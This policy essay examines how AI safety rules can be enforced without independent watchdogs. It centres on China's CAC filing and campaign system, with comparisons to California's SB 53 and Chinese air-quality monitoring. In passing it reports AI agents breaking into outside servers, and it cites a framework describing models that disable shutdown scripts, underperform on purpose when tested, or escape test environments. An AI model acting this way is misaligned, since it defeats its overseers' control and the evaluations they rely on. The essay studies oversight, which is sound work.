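# Enforcing AI safety rules where independent watchdogs cannot operate

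## What independent watchdogs do, and what is missing without them

AI safety rules are requirements that governments place on companies that build AI models, or that companies adopt themselves, to keep the models from causing serious harm. A typical rule requires companies to test new models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Enforcing the rule means finding out whether a company did the testing and penalizing it if it did not.

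An independent watchdog is a person or body that can find and publish a breach without the permission of the government or company concerned. In open countries, journalists, campaign groups, outside researchers and employees who report their own employers do this work alongside government inspectors. Many states control or forbid such watchdogs. Among those states, China matters most for AI because its companies build some of the strongest models in the world.

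Suppose a state without independent watchdogs requires a dangerous-capability test before release. A company running late skips the test and files made-up results. The local official who receives them does not want to delay the region's best-known firm. Newspapers cannot print the story, outside groups cannot inspect the records, and the engineer who knows the truth has good reason to keep quiet. Could the government, or anyone abroad, find out?

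### Four jobs and two audiences

Watchdogs do four jobs: they detect breaches, confirm them, publicize them, and protect the people who report them. An arrangement that replaces one of these jobs may do nothing for the others. Confirmation is needed because tips also come from rivals, people with grudges, and people who misunderstood what they saw. Publication gets the news to those who can act on it, including people the company would rather keep uninformed. If the people who report breaches are not protected, others will not come forward.

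A skipped test is harder to detect than most breaches. Waste dumped by a factory leaves traces in the river, whereas a skipped test leaves a gap in the company's own files, and the released model may behave well for months. Outsiders can test the model after release, but only insiders know what the company did before then. Protecting insiders therefore matters more for AI than for pollution.

A government that wants to control its own companies often doesn't need public reports. Confidential ones are enough if nobody suppresses them before they reach the right ministry. People abroad need evidence that the home government could not have forged or withheld, so a ministry hotline can keep the government well informed without informing anyone abroad.

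### From the company to a foreign government

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which a superior (the principal) relies on a subordinate (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. In AI regulation, several of these relationships form a chain. The company knows whether it ran the test. The local official knows the company's paperwork, and may depend on the company for local growth, tax revenue and a promotion. The central regulator mostly knows what local officials report. A foreign government knows what the central regulator chooses to disclose and what its own intelligence services can find out.

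Some reports of breaches are lost at each step. If each party passed on 60% of the breaches it knew about, the local official would hear of 60%, the central regulator of 36% and the foreign government of about 22%. The central regulator is the local official's principal and wants the truth from below, but in its dealings with foreign governments it is the agent and has its own reasons to keep quiet about a national champion.

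A journalist who talks to the engineer skips all of this and informs everyone at once. State inspectors, automatic measurement and monitoring from abroad are partial substitutes. Some are captured, meaning the monitor comes to serve the party it is meant to monitor, as happened with companies hired to run air-quality stations in China.

### When the risk of discovery deters

A company that weighs the financial risks will not break a rule if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If breaking the rule would gain it $10 million and the penalty is $50 million, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter it.

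No single check needs to catch most breaches. If three independent checks each catch 10% of breaches, the chance that a breach slips past all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The remaining 27.1% chance of detection is enough to deter. That result no longer holds if a single official has power over all three checks.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Deters a gain of 10? |
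|---|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 10% | 10% | 5 | No |
| Three independent checks of 10% each | 27.1% | 13.6 | Yes |
| Three checks under three officials, one of whom switches off his own half the time | 23.1% | 11.5 | Yes |
| Three checks under one official, who switches off all of them half the time | 13.6% | 6.8 | No |

Detection would fall below 20% even if the official in the last row switched the checks off only a little more than a quarter of the time. A state could restore deterrence in this example by raising the penalty to about 74, but a heavier penalty also raises the bribe a company would pay the official.

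False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a company gains less from honesty if a hostile tip or a faulty test can get it punished anyway. To deter cheating, a guilty company's risk of punishment must exceed an honest company's by more than 20 percentage points. With three working checks and an 8% chance that an honest company gets punished, the difference is 19.1 points, which is too small. Confirming accusations therefore matters to deterrence as much as detecting violations does.

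The formula is incomplete because companies do not know the odds, some breaches come from haste or confusion, and being first to market with a strong model may be worth far more than any fine. It still explains why the number of inspectors is a poor measure of enforcement if they all answer to the same person.

### Why a ruler may want some independent information

A ruler has the same problem with officials that the regulator has with companies, and a free press would help. In the model that Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) present in *Why Resource-poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, free media help a dictator give bureaucrats incentives to perform by revealing who is failing, but citizens find out too. A ruler who relies on oil revenue has less need of competent officials, so the model predicts less media freedom in resource-rich dictatorships. The paper found support for this in data on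 many countries over time.

*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models a ruler who fears that discontented people may rise together if they learn how many others share their grievance. Under some conditions, the regime's best policy is to permit investigative reporting on lower officials and to vary the amount with the level of social tension. This gives it much of the benefit of a free press without the danger of a coordinated uprising. In an extension of the model, the regime may restrict the press more when more information escapes its control, for instance through the internet.

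This kind of control has a drawback for the ruler. Suppose the censor allows ten damaging reports a month. In a month with eight scandals, all eight appear, but in a month with sixty, only ten do, so each offender has a one-in-six chance of exposure. With the penalty of 50 from before, the expected penalty is 8.3, which is less than the gain of 10, so deterrence fails in the month when misconduct is worst. The censor wants readers to be unable to tell a bad month from a terrible one, but the government can't tell either unless it has other sources.

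Evidence from China fits the idea of selective tolerance. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) bases the finding in its title on millions of posts, collected from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) reports a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, which indicated that censors tend to tolerate criticism of the government's performance and block challenges to the Party's leading role. Criticism that mixed the two was far more likely to be censored. Shao's sample is small and both studies are years old, so they support the general pattern better than any claim about where censors draw the line today.

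Reports of a skipped AI test would probably be tolerated less often than reports of a local land scandal. Lorentzen's bargain works because the targets are lower officials, whose failures do not discredit the central government. Leading AI companies are few and nationally famous, and the AI regulator is a central body. A report that a company skipped a test criticises performance, but a report that the regulator knew about it comes close to the mixed kind of criticism.

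### Press, foreign groups and insiders in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of public AI services, and companies must file their services with it before launch. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, places the CAC directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. Its researcher Alex Colville found that the AI safety standards the CAC released in March 2025 put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. The propaganda system therefore helps judge AI models and also helps decide what newspapers may print about them. In terms of the worked example, one authority can disable several checks. Provincial censors also have their own motive to suppress bad local news, because it can damage the careers of the officials they serve.

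China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, puts foreign campaign groups under police supervision. A group must register with the public security authorities and find an approved Chinese sponsor before it opens an office. Police may enter its premises, question its staff and examine its accounts. A foreign group that wanted to audit an AI company would need a sponsor willing to endorse the audit.

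Insiders who report violations in China face a patchwork of rules and no unified whistleblower law, according to the law firm CMS's *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026), but the state does pay for information. Market regulators offer individuals up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations, and Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026) reported the same ceiling, about $143,000, for securities and futures cases. A May 2025 notice offers rewards to insiders who report unsafe drugs and medical devices. According to Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, schemes that combine money with protection are most common in finance. None of these schemes was designed for AI models.

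Protection for whistleblowers is weaker than the rewards suggest. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Corruption 2026*, explain that Chinese authorities must keep a tipster's identity confidential and that retaliation can lead to detention or imprisonment. But another CMS guide, *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, finds no statutory protection in labour law against dismissing a whistleblower. Both may be right if the state punishes some retaliation but gives the dismissed employee no general claim. Under the labour inspection rules that CMS cites, an employer that ignores an order to undo retaliation faces a fine of 2,000 to 20,000 yuan, at most a fiftieth of the top reward.

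According to the World Law Group's *2024 WLG Whistleblower Guide* (2024), the authorities may have to disclose a whistleblower's identity where national security or significant public safety interests are at stake, and a report of a dangerous model could easily meet that description. A person who makes a false accusation risks civil and criminal liability, with up to three years in prison for serious defamation. An engineer who copies internal test files as proof might also face a trade-secret claim under national rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 (Llinks, 2026).

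All of these arrangements send information to the state. They can help the government, the first audience, if the official who receives the report wants to hear it. The outbreak in Wuhan at the end of 2019 showed how official channels can fail when the official does not. People abroad learn nothing directly from these arrangements.

China has expert bodies that work on AI risk in public. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes it as a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. At the time, it showed few signs of testing models itself. Some members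 did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests ranged from political content to whether a model could advise on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. The people in these bodies have expertise and access, and several appear to be sincerely worried about catastrophe. But their influence depends on good relations with the government, and they would put it at risk by publishing a finding that the government wants to keep quiet.

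### The same gap in open countries

Even in open countries, legal protection for AI whistleblowers can be narrow. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers the largest AI developers, those training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger or a breach of the act to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

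SB 53 is weakest on publication. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General publishes only an anonymised summary each year. But the largest developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and they face a civil penalty for false statements about how they apply their own safety rules. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in that group. At the 27.1% detection rate in the worked example, the expected fine is at most $271,000 per violation. Lawsuits and lost reputation may cost much more.

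A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed the limits of protection for safety researchers. The company dismissed three of them, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the reason was the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

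It is still unclear which account is right, but the law is fairly clear. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He added that the law probably should not protect them. There is a case for that view, since details of how a company secures its models could help an attacker. But the people best able to confirm a safety complaint are often in those outside groups.

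Internal channels were not enough at OpenAI. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the company on 29 October, in a letter summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast. In another case, Nolan reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, and the public found out when independent researchers revealed it.

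Those researchers did not need OpenAI's permission. Neither did the newspaper that broke the news of the firings, the dismissed staff who responded publicly, or the members of Congress who demanded a reply by 13 November. Legal protection for insiders is patchy in both California and China. The larger difference is that in California, a story blocked in one channel can still come out through another.

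Democracies lose much of that advantage in classified programmes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a company skips a test on a model it builds for a secret military programme, journalists and outside evaluators cannot check, and an engineer who tells them may go to prison. Only people the state has cleared, such as internal inspectors and legislative committees, can inspect the programme, and they depend on its own officials for much of what they see.

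## China's AI rules: filing before release and campaigns after it

China already has a rule much like the one in the worked example. A company filing a generative AI service with the CAC must assess the service's safety, submit the results and wait for officials to accept them. The government learns a lot from these filings about what a chatbot will say, but much less about whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

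### One company's route to approval

Nick Corvino, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, learned how filing works by posing as a customer. For the newsletter's March 2026 article *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, he wrote to businesses that help with filing and claimed to represent a student start-up at Peking University that had fine-tuned, or further trained, one of Alibaba's Qwen models for its own product.

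Such a start-up would first have to find out whether it must file. The duty covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice includes chatbots open to the public. Apps that only call a model someone else has filed face a lighter procedure and register with the local cyberspace office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Corvino's start-up had altered the model, and the vendors quoted prices for a full filing.

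The start-up then needs a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages that explains where its training data came from and what security measures it has taken. One vendor said that in some industries the paperwork can run to over 500 pages. The start-up also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, which the service uses to intercept messages. The terms are spread over the CAC's 31 categories of risk, from political sensitivity to violence and discrimination.

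A company also has to test its model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account that ChinaTalk cites. The model should refuse some, such as a request to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. It should answer the ordinary ones, because refusing too much also counts as a failure.

The start-up submits all this to its local cyberspace office. The office reviews the application, and the filing is complete once the national CAC accepts it. The review typically takes two to five months. If the application is rejected, the start-up may have to begin again, and a year could pass before launch. Alibaba has to meet the same requirements, but the cost hardly matters to a company that size.

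After approval, the service joins a public list, and the app must show users the name of the model and its filing number.

The list is growing quickly, mostly through registration, the lighter procedure. At the end of August 2026, 1,112 services had completed filing and 731 apps had registered, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Two months later, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations. Of the 357 additions, 224 were registrations. The state relies mainly on the underlying model's filing for information about the safety of those 224 apps, so a false statement in one popular model's report carries over to every app that uses it.

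### What the test questions can show

A bank of 20,000 questions is a serious test of the things it covers. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. If the start-up's model answers all 20,000 questions acceptably, that limit is 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. With 70,000 questions, it is about 1 in 23,000.

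The rule assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what users will ask. They probably are not, because users think of things that the people who wrote the question bank did not. Even if they were, a popular chatbot that answered 10 million questions a day with a failure rate of 1 in 6,700 would produce about 1,500 bad answers daily. A regulator that cares about each one has to keep checking after launch.

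A company would be foolish to fake the results in this part of the filing, because it would save little work and run a real risk of exposure. An official who doubts the results can check them by typing prompts into the app. A rival or a user can do the same and take a screenshot of the answers.

Tests for dangerous capabilities lack that protection. Testing whether a model can give a novice effective help with a biological weapon takes people who know biology and try hard, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the state required such a test, it would depend far more on the company's own report.

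The service applies its list of blocked terms outside the model, so the list does not carry over when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it elsewhere.

### Vendors who write the paperwork

Corvino found the vendors on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One vendor said it writes the registration materials in 15 working days and leaves improving the model to the customer. It refunds the whole fee if the CAC rejects the application. Others offer to keep revising the materials until they pass.

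The report is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Its writer may never have seen the model run and has to rely on the customer's account of where the training data came from. The writer is also paid only if the application succeeds, which is a reason to leave out bad news.

The refund suggests that many of these vendors' applications get through, but not necessarily most of them. A vendor who charges 50,000 yuan and spends 20,000 on each application breaks even if 40% of them succeed.

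None of this proves fraud. Corvino collected quotes from several sellers, and the article describes no case of a vendor inventing a test result. Companies everywhere hire consultants for regulatory paperwork, and a consultant who knows the common reasons for rejection may make an honest report more complete. But a reviewer cannot tell from the paperwork whether the tests took place. A vendor who had never seen the model could write up invented results, like those in the worked example, without knowing they were invented.

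The vendor also adds a reporting link between the engineer and the central regulator. If each link passes on 60% of known breaches, as assumed earlier, the share that reaches the central regulator falls from 36% to about 22%.

Local governments have reasons to want applications to succeed. According to ChinaTalk, many cities and districts make a completed filing a condition for rewards, research subsidies or help with computing costs, which can run into millions of yuan. Regional leaders also have their careers to consider. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from China's main AI conference, that superiors assess these leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. The first three favour quick approval, while social stability favours strictness about political content, which officials already check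 hardest in filings. Omitting a biological-weapons test would not hurt a leader's record on any of the four until something went wrong.

More serious firms also work in this market. RealAI, for example, publishes research on AI safety and sells adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhipu, a leading developer, has said that it uses services from the technology company NetEase to assess its models for dangerous capabilities before release. But Zhipu describes this testing as its own practice, and ChinaTalk found that the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely emphasise chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, or models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

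### Campaigns after release

Once services are running, the CAC relies heavily on campaigns in which local offices and companies jointly target a chosen kind of misconduct. On 2 September 2026 it reported on the second phase of a campaign against AI misuse, in a notice Xinhua published as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, penalised over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms minors.

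Provinces ran the campaign differently. Shanghai's office pressed platforms to inspect themselves. Zhejiang's office visited major platforms one by one to give compliance advice and punished a batch of apps with serious problems, while Guangdong's office ordered corrections to particular apps. Companies did much of the work. Video and social media platforms expanded their databases of faces and voices to catch impersonation, and the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo rechecked apps already in their stores.

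App stores are a good place to enforce the rules. A regulator that can pressure four of them does not need an inspector for every app, and an app removed from them loses most of its access to new users.

The totals are hard to interpret because the CAC gave no estimate of how much unlawful content it had missed. A higher figure next year could mean better enforcement or simply more violations. The 2,400 websites and apps outnumber the 1,843 services that had filed or registered by the end of August, so some of them had probably never been through either procedure, but the notice does not give their number. The totals also combine offences of very different seriousness. The CAC listed people who faked disaster footage alongside accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with distorted characters.

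The worst offenders in the notice are mostly small. The CAC used asterisks to mask some characters in the names of penalised accounts and of four AI services that hosted sexual or otherwise harmful material. For services that refuse to make corrections, it listed warnings, fines, removal and closure, but it did not say how large the fines would be.

The same notice portrays the big developers as willing helpers. It reports that ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their checks on training material and output. But *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改* (2026), from the Guangdong news outlet 羊城派, reports that regulators had pressed the four to carry out special self-inspections and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. In both accounts, the companies were looking for their own breaches.

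There is little public evidence of penalties against a large AI company in 2026. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. Mills writes for a small trade site, and the September notice mentions neither product, so the claim needs a better source.

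Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video in China must carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Anyone using an app can check for a visible label, so the regulator does not need an insider, a laboratory or the company's cooperation to do so.

### Reporting incidents within four hours

The state needs companies to report failures that neither users nor inspectors can see. Under rules in force since November 2025, a company that runs a network in China must report a "relatively major" security incident within 4 hours of discovering it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025). A full report is due within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of the end of the incident. Such incidents include a leak of personal data on a million people and a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan.

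Companies and the individuals responsible can be penalized for late, missing or false reports. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fines for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies and 1 million yuan for individuals. Prompt and open reporting may reduce or remove a company's liability.

The maximum fine is close to California's $1 million, and a large developer could pay it just as easily. At the 27.1% detection rate in the worked example, a company that broke the rules would expect to pay about 2.7 million yuan. Having its service shut down would hurt the company far more, so the main deterrent is probably the threat of closure rather than the fines.

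Lawmakers wrote the rules on incidents for data leaks and outages, and the rules work for those but fit loss of control badly. If a Chinese company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a foreign company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company might not have to report it, because the Chinese rules seem to cover only incidents inside China's borders. It might also not have to report a break-in inside China that leaked little data and cost little money. A model that hid its abilities from its testers might be the most alarming event of the year, but it would cause no loss to report.

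The amended law mentions AI for the first time. It promises state support for research, data and computing infrastructure, as well as stronger ethical norms and safety oversight. The organisation Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that this mainly signals policy and creates no new binding duties for AI developers. A few months earlier, the standards committee TC260 had issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They help companies classify and grade incidents but do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

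### Weapons and loss of control in the frameworks

Chinese regulators have acknowledged these risks on paper for years. In 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

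The third edition came out on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew on a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies to write it.

TC260, the committee that writes China's technical standards for AI safety, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in 2026. The risks it lists include models that seize system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions. In the reported cases it cites, some models altered or disabled the script that was meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or broke out of the test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

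The weapons passages are clearest on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that attackers could use AI to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons, and that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to carry out an attack. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the CAC had also flagged risks where AI and biology meet.

China does not appear to back its filings and campaigns with any binding test of a model's dangerous capabilities. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as "not mandatory" in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), though regulators may use it as a benchmark. China's first national AI security standards, from 2025, focus on current harms, as AI Safety in China noted at the time.

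In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour. Reuters reported no test that an agent must pass.

Ethics review has more legal force. Under rules from April 2026, companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Certain high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts, and a service centre may not do both reviews of the same project, a rule clearly meant to keep reviewers independent. But the ordinary committee belongs to the institution that wants to do the project, and technical bodies were still planning the standards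 for what it must examine.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its AI safety benchmark in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China found that the testing CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that range. CAICT has also published its results without naming the models. Such a benchmark can show the ministry where the industry is weak, but it does not stop a release.

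China may introduce more AI safety measures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July on a state project to build a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are far removed from weapons. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026) describes a wider plan for standards that would cover AI systems from development to use. The November reports it draws on gave no timetable.

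Officials may be delaying partly because they do not expect the danger soon. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank made that judgement before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and the third framework appears to reflect that kind of event.

Caution about new law may be another reason. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as being in no hurry to add binding rules after its first ones on generative AI, and as keeping its influence through the yearly frameworks. But the CAC can move fast when it wants to. A draft regulation on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuing emotional contact, appeared in December 2025. The final version, which bans virtual partners for minors, was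 in force by 15 July 2026.

### Power over companies, and how the state uses it

Beijing has considerable power to order developers to make AI safer. The CAC decides whether a public AI service may launch, and hundreds of developers already go through its procedure, so it could add a dangerous-capability test to its filing requirements without creating a new institution. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are also seeking shares in AI start-ups and that DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, is now partly state-owned. Developers told Graylin that they follow the government's rules but already find them burdensome.

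But the state has used that power for its own priorities. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said "safety" meant security and control of information. Biological and chemical misuse received little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. ChinaTalk adds that the authorities hardly reacted when leading Chinese developers did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The offences targeted in the September campaign also suggest that the state put its own priorities first.

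Paul Triolo came away from the conference with a different impression. Writing in the same collection, he saw a major change since 2025 and pointed to the growing number of Chinese institutions that test advanced models. President Xi Jinping had opened the conference by saying that AI should "always remain under human control". Companies have also begun to act. In the autumn of 2026, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and new limits on the help Moonshot's Kimi gives with cyberattacks.

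The Chinese state has power over AI companies, has used it mainly to control content, and is increasingly interested in catastrophic risk. The harder problem is that the state can have power over a company without knowing what the company did. If the CAC added a biological-weapons test to the filing, the first evidence it received would be a report, perhaps by a vendor on a contingent fee, that had passed through a local office with reasons to approve it. Millions of users would soon expose a false report about political content, but to catch a false report about weapons, the CAC would need its own testers who could demand the model and examine it.

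The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills for that job. It trains advanced models and runs OpenCompass, a large platform for evaluating them. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to other developers' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect approval. It also competes with the companies it would be judging. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since March 2026, which at least puts people who understand the problem close to those who write the standards. Developers are close to them too. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to the 2025 framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). This is normal for technical standards, but it would matter more if the framework became a condition of release.

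State ownership could make enforcement easier or harder. A government with a stake in DeepSeek can ask for internal documents that an ordinary regulator would struggle to get, but it would also lose money and prestige if those documents showed that the company had skipped a test.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even what the authorities want. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. But the heads of Chinese AI companies told visitors to the Shanghai conference that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. Graylin could not say whether the companies were unaware of the plan, the officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than it sounded. By late October, Concordia was analysing new export controls on AI and reassuring readers that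 the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

### What the public can see

The CAC publishes enough to show that it is active, but the authorities keep to themselves almost everything an outsider would need to judge the quality of its work.

| Information | What the authorities hold | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Approved services | The full application | A list of services, with new totals every two months |
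| Refused applications | The full application | Neither names nor totals in the CAC's notices |
| Safety assessment reports and test results | Whatever the company or its vendor submitted | No results in the CAC's notices |
| Penalties | Case files in local and central offices | Campaign totals, and examples with partly hidden names |
| Security incidents | Reports from the companies concerned | No sign of regular publication |
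| CAICT's safety tests | Results for each model | Some results, without the models' names |

The lack of published refusals is the most damaging gap in the public record. If the CAC had turned down ten models for giving too much help with pathogens, the record would look the same as it does now, so the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that the CAC never checks for such help. Without published refusals, a developer with a dangerous model also cannot learn from another's rejection, and a foreign government cannot tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.

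Some of this secrecy has reasons behind it. A full report on how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent would help people who want to misuse it, and companies have trade secrets in their training data. But those reasons don't justify withholding the number of refusals or the name of a model that failed on a broad category of risk.

In its third framework, TC260 lists supervision by society alongside government supervision and industry self-discipline, and notes that closed models' safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission third-party assessments, according to The Straits Times, and envisage security researchers testing open models. Beijing has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

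For now, some of the most specific public evidence about a Chinese model comes from abroad. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not need the CAC's permission to publish, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the controls of its test environment.

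## Air-quality monitors in Chinese cities: automation, then hired operators

The CAC learns about AI models mostly from documents that companies write and local offices pass on. China's environment ministry used to learn about air pollution in much the same way, from cities that reported on themselves. Between 2012 and 2014, it had the cities' instruments send their readings straight to Beijing, and in 2016 it handed the instruments to private companies that it chose and paid. Economists have studied both changes closely because they can compare the official readings with satellite measurements.

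### Why a city would lower its own numbers

For decades Beijing judged city leaders mainly on economic growth. From 2011, when a new five-year plan began, mayors also had to meet environmental targets to qualify for promotion (Axbard and Deng 2020, *Informed Enforcement*). In January 2014 the ministry signed "contracts" with all 31 provinces, each requiring a set percentage cut in particle pollution by 2017, and the provinces passed targets down to their cities.

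A party secretary, the top official in a Chinese city, might have a steelworks near the centre and hope for a provincial post. Closing the works would clean the air but reduce jobs and growth, which also count towards promotion. Reporting a lower pollution figure would help the secretary's record without hurting either. It was also easy, because the city's own environmental bureau collected the readings and the ministry did not validate them. The bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a smaller number. This is the principal–agent problem again, and the promotion rule made it worse, since any reward for clean air also gives officials a reason to fake the readings.

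Researchers had already noticed suspicious results from cities near a score of 100 on the official index, an important threshold, but the US embassy in Beijing did more to change things. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 2008 the embassy began tweeting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across. The readings were typically higher than the official statistics, and residents began to doubt the government's figures. The embassy was acting as an independent watchdog, and the government's wish to regain public trust was one reason for the new monitoring network.

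### What changed when the instruments reported directly

The ministry automated the network in three waves, at an expected cost of more than 2 billion yuan. Most of the money paid for instruments to measure pollutants the cities had not measured before. For PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, the cities kept their existing instruments and method. Each station now sent its readings to the central government and to public websites every hour, and the system raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

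The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so a sudden change in the readings on the day of the switch would point to the people who had been handling the data. Greenstone and colleagues looked for such a change using regression discontinuity. For each station, they fitted one trend line to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, then measured the gap between the lines on the day itself. Weather, traffic and factory output vary all the time, but there is no reason for them to jump on the day a city connects its monitors. If one line ends at 65 micrograms per cubic metre and the next begins at 100, the best estimate is that the city had been under-reporting by 35.

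They made one such comparison for each of the 654 stations, in 123 cities, whose exact automation date they had. The average gap was 35 micrograms, or 35% of the average level after automation. The published version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), describes the rise as immediate and lasting. The researchers also reconstructed the earlier record from satellite and weather data, and estimated that the true PM10 average was 29% higher than the cities had reported.

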